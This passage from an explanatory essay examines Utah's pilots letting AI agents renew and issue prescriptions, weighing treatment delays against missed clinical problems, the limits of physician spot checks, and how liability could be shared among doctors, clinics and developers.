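In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and it argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) correctly replied that a physician was reviewing every refill in the first phase, but it did not address the later phases.

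Surescripts can show that a patient collected her tablets, but not that her kidneys have since begun to fail, that she is pregnant, or that a hospital told her to stop taking them. To address this gap, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered requiring access to the patient's full health record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or have a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline for a reason.

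It gave two main reasons for not going further: many ordinary renewals also rely on little information, and the drug list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The second reason is weakened by the list's inclusion of metformin and levothyroxine, since the memo describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and includes thyroid tests among the useful contents of a full record. The memo also acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term care, which is what the pilot covers.

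The memo proposed tighter rules for some riskier drugs. Flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, would come off the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned procedures before each renewal, and any "yes" would go to a physician. They would start with a 30-day supply and see a physician at about day 90. The state's slides list one drug as removed, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports two.

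Utah has meanwhile allowed AI more autonomy. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering first prescriptions for acne, written by AI from a scan of the patient's face and a medical history. HealthDay reports that the prescriptions are limited to eight creams, gels and similar treatments. A physician checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, those for the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two other new pilots. One is for refills, and in the other an agent assigns diagnosis codes from a questionnaire and drafts pelvic-floor exercises.

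### The case for more autonomy

Supporters of autonomy point to the shortage of clinicians. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), a senior executive at Intermountain Health expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. According to an estimate cited in the state's memo, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. If they can't use the agent, these adults may go several weeks without their drug.

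Delay can harm patients, as bad decisions can. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* reports that Doctronic's founders argue "the status quo is the biggest risk" and cite an estimate of 125,000 US deaths a year from people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Slow renewals don't cause most of those deaths. Patients also forget, dislike the side effects or can't afford the drug, and one founder attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, in which he includes cost.

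An agent that renews prescriptions without a clinician is safer only if it seriously harms fewer patients than delayed renewals do. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients who need a renewal, 5% would go without their drug for a month, and one in 200 of those would be seriously harmed, which makes 2.5 injuries. An agent that removed the delay would be safer if it seriously harmed one patient in the group, but more dangerous if it harmed five. The Utah pilot has not yet measured how often the agent or delays cause serious harm.

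Supporters can also point out that the physician the agent replaces may check little. According to the state's memo, covering clinicians often approve refill requests from a queue with limited review of recent tests. A clinician's review can also make a good decision worse, as it sometimes did with g-AMIE's diagnoses. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, argues that the pilot deserves serious analysis because many long-term prescriptions change little and renewals add unpaid work. If the physician's approval is only a formality, patients would lose nothing without it, and doctors would have more time for people who need them.

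### The case against

An agent on a phone can't feel a swollen leg or notice that a patient has become confused. The American College of Physicians argues that a refill request may be a chance to spot a worsening condition. Doctronic's list includes albuterol inhalers and nitroglycerin, which relieve attacks of asthma and angina. A patient who asks for an early refill of either drug may be having more attacks. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or rash at a renewal, leaving the clinician to work out whether the drug caused it.

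An agent can ask about all of these, perhaps more consistently than a tired doctor. But dangerous cases are rare, so a small pilot may not include one. If one renewal in 1,000 involves a hidden serious problem, and each patient has one renewal, there is a 78% chance that none of the first 250 patients has such a problem. For the 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the chance is still 29%.

Spot checks in the third phase would find few of these cases. If the agent approved 10,000 renewals a month and ten were dangerous, a random 10% sample would contain one of them on average, and the patient might already have taken the drug. Sampling can reveal a pattern of errors but does little to protect individual patients. Physicians could find more problems by reviewing all renewals of the riskier drugs and fewer of the rest.

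Mello also warns of scope creep, in which people accept a limited use that soon becomes much larger. Utah went from renewals to first prescriptions in about ten months. The new drugs are safer than many on the old list, which makes the expansion easier to defend. But Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, and one of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. Such tuning would be reasonable if the system were handing requests to clinicians unnecessarily, but the company has a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion.

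The argument about delay supports a narrower kind of autonomy than Utah's. Under a rule the memo cites, Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. An agent could do the same for low-risk drugs while a clinician obtains the record and reviews the case. This would prevent most gaps in treatment without allowing months of renewals without review. But it would save clinicians less time and would not help a patient who has no clinician to take over.

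### Who is liable?

Suppose a clinic gives a physician an hour to approve 60 prescription renewals. She signs one for a blood thinner without noticing that the patient reported black stools, and the patient bleeds to death.

Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* explains that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. A court would usually ask what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, and having only a minute to review it is unlikely to excuse her completely, since she could have refused to sign. The clinic may also be liable, both as her employer and for setting a workload that made proper review impossible. The developer may be liable if the agent should have handed the case over as urgent. According to Mello, courts have not yet settled how far an AI company shares a doctor's responsibility, mostly because few such claims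 have reached them.

Doctronic's position on liability has been contradictory. Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that the company had malpractice insurance holding its agent to the same standard as a physician. But according to the state's memo, Doctronic's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would usually be $200. The memo proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot, and the state's slides list clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

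Utah's contract protects some clinicians from professional discipline, but patients keep their right to sue. The protection covers a provider who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. On a plain reading, a doctor who calls a patient to check something could lose this protection. There is some logic in this, because she is then practising medicine in the usual way, but it gives a cautious doctor a reason not to call.

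The state also can't waive federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. A later administration could decide to.

The clinic and the developer have little financial reason to give the doctor more time if she carries all the liability, while she has less reason to read carefully if the developer carries all of it. It would be fairer to hold each of them liable for what they could have prevented. The developer would answer for a missing question about bleeding, the clinic for the one-minute limit, and the doctor for ignoring a warning she had time to read. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, make part of this easier. They treat software as a product,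 so an injured patient can claim for a defect without proving that the developer was negligent.

Licensing is another form of accountability. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has called for a licensing framework for AI. Utah is considering one model in which an agent would complete training evaluated by the FDA and a "digital residency" monitored by the state. Unlike suspending one doctor's licence, suspending an agent's could leave thousands of people without prescription renewals on the same day, so the state would need to plan for them in advance.

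Courts and licensing boards would also need to know how the doctor reviewed each report. A log of how long each report stayed open and whether the doctor looked at the patient's answers could help them tell a careless doctor from one whose clinic allowed only a minute per case.
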